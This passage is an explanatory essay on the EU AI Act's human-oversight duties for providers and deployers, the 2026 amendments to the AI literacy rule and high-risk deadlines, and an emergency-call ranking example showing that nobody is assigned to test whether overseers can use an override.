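The EU's AI Act also divides responsibility between the designer (the "provider") and the operating organisation (the "deployer"). It uses "operator" to mean these companies, not the person at the controls. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or emergency calls.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's abilities, its limits and the known circumstances in which it could be dangerous. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

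- understand its limits and notice when it is behaving abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Separating the last two is useful because, if software ranks an emergency call too low, a dispatcher needs to move that call up the list without stopping the software for every other caller.

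The deployer's main duty, under Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Authority matters because a dispatcher who needs a manager's permission to change the ranking may be unable to correct it in time. Under Article 9, the provider must also consider what training it can expect the deployer to have, and provide training itself "where appropriate".

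Article 4 also applies to AI systems that are not high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the change. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

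The change to Article 4 is defensible because no employer can guarantee what every employee will learn, and a vague duty to ensure "sufficient" literacy was hard to enforce. It also keeps the stricter duty in Article 26 for high-risk systems. But it shifts attention from what employees know to what their employer has offered them, so a company could comply by running a course that teaches its staff very little.

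The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Articles 13, 14 and 26 set out what companies will have to do, but nobody can yet say how regulators will enforce them.

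Some products may never come directly under all these duties. Most of the Act does not apply to AI in aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws. For some other products, a new provision lets the Commission limit the provider's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where existing safety law gives equal or better protection. The provision does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

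The Act does not settle who must test whether the person overseeing a system can actually use the override. Suppose an ambulance service buys software that ranks emergency calls. The provider's instructions warn that it sometimes ranks strokes too low, and dispatchers can press a button to move a call up the list. The service gives them a two-hour course and authority to use the button. The provider and the service could each reasonably believe they had complied, even though nobody had tested in a practice session whether the dispatchers would notice a stroke call ranked too low.

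The provider has to show that its design allows effective oversight, but it may never meet the dispatchers. The ambulance service has to choose competent people, although the Act provides no standard test of competence or outside examiner. A regulator could investigate after a complaint or an accident, and would then have to decide whether the two-hour course had been enough.

The aviation system would be difficult to copy here because the FAA evaluates a small number of aircraft types, while companies use AI systems in very different workplaces. A provider can also change its software far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. The Act sets no deadline for retraining the dispatchers after an update, so the provider and the ambulance service would have to agree on one.
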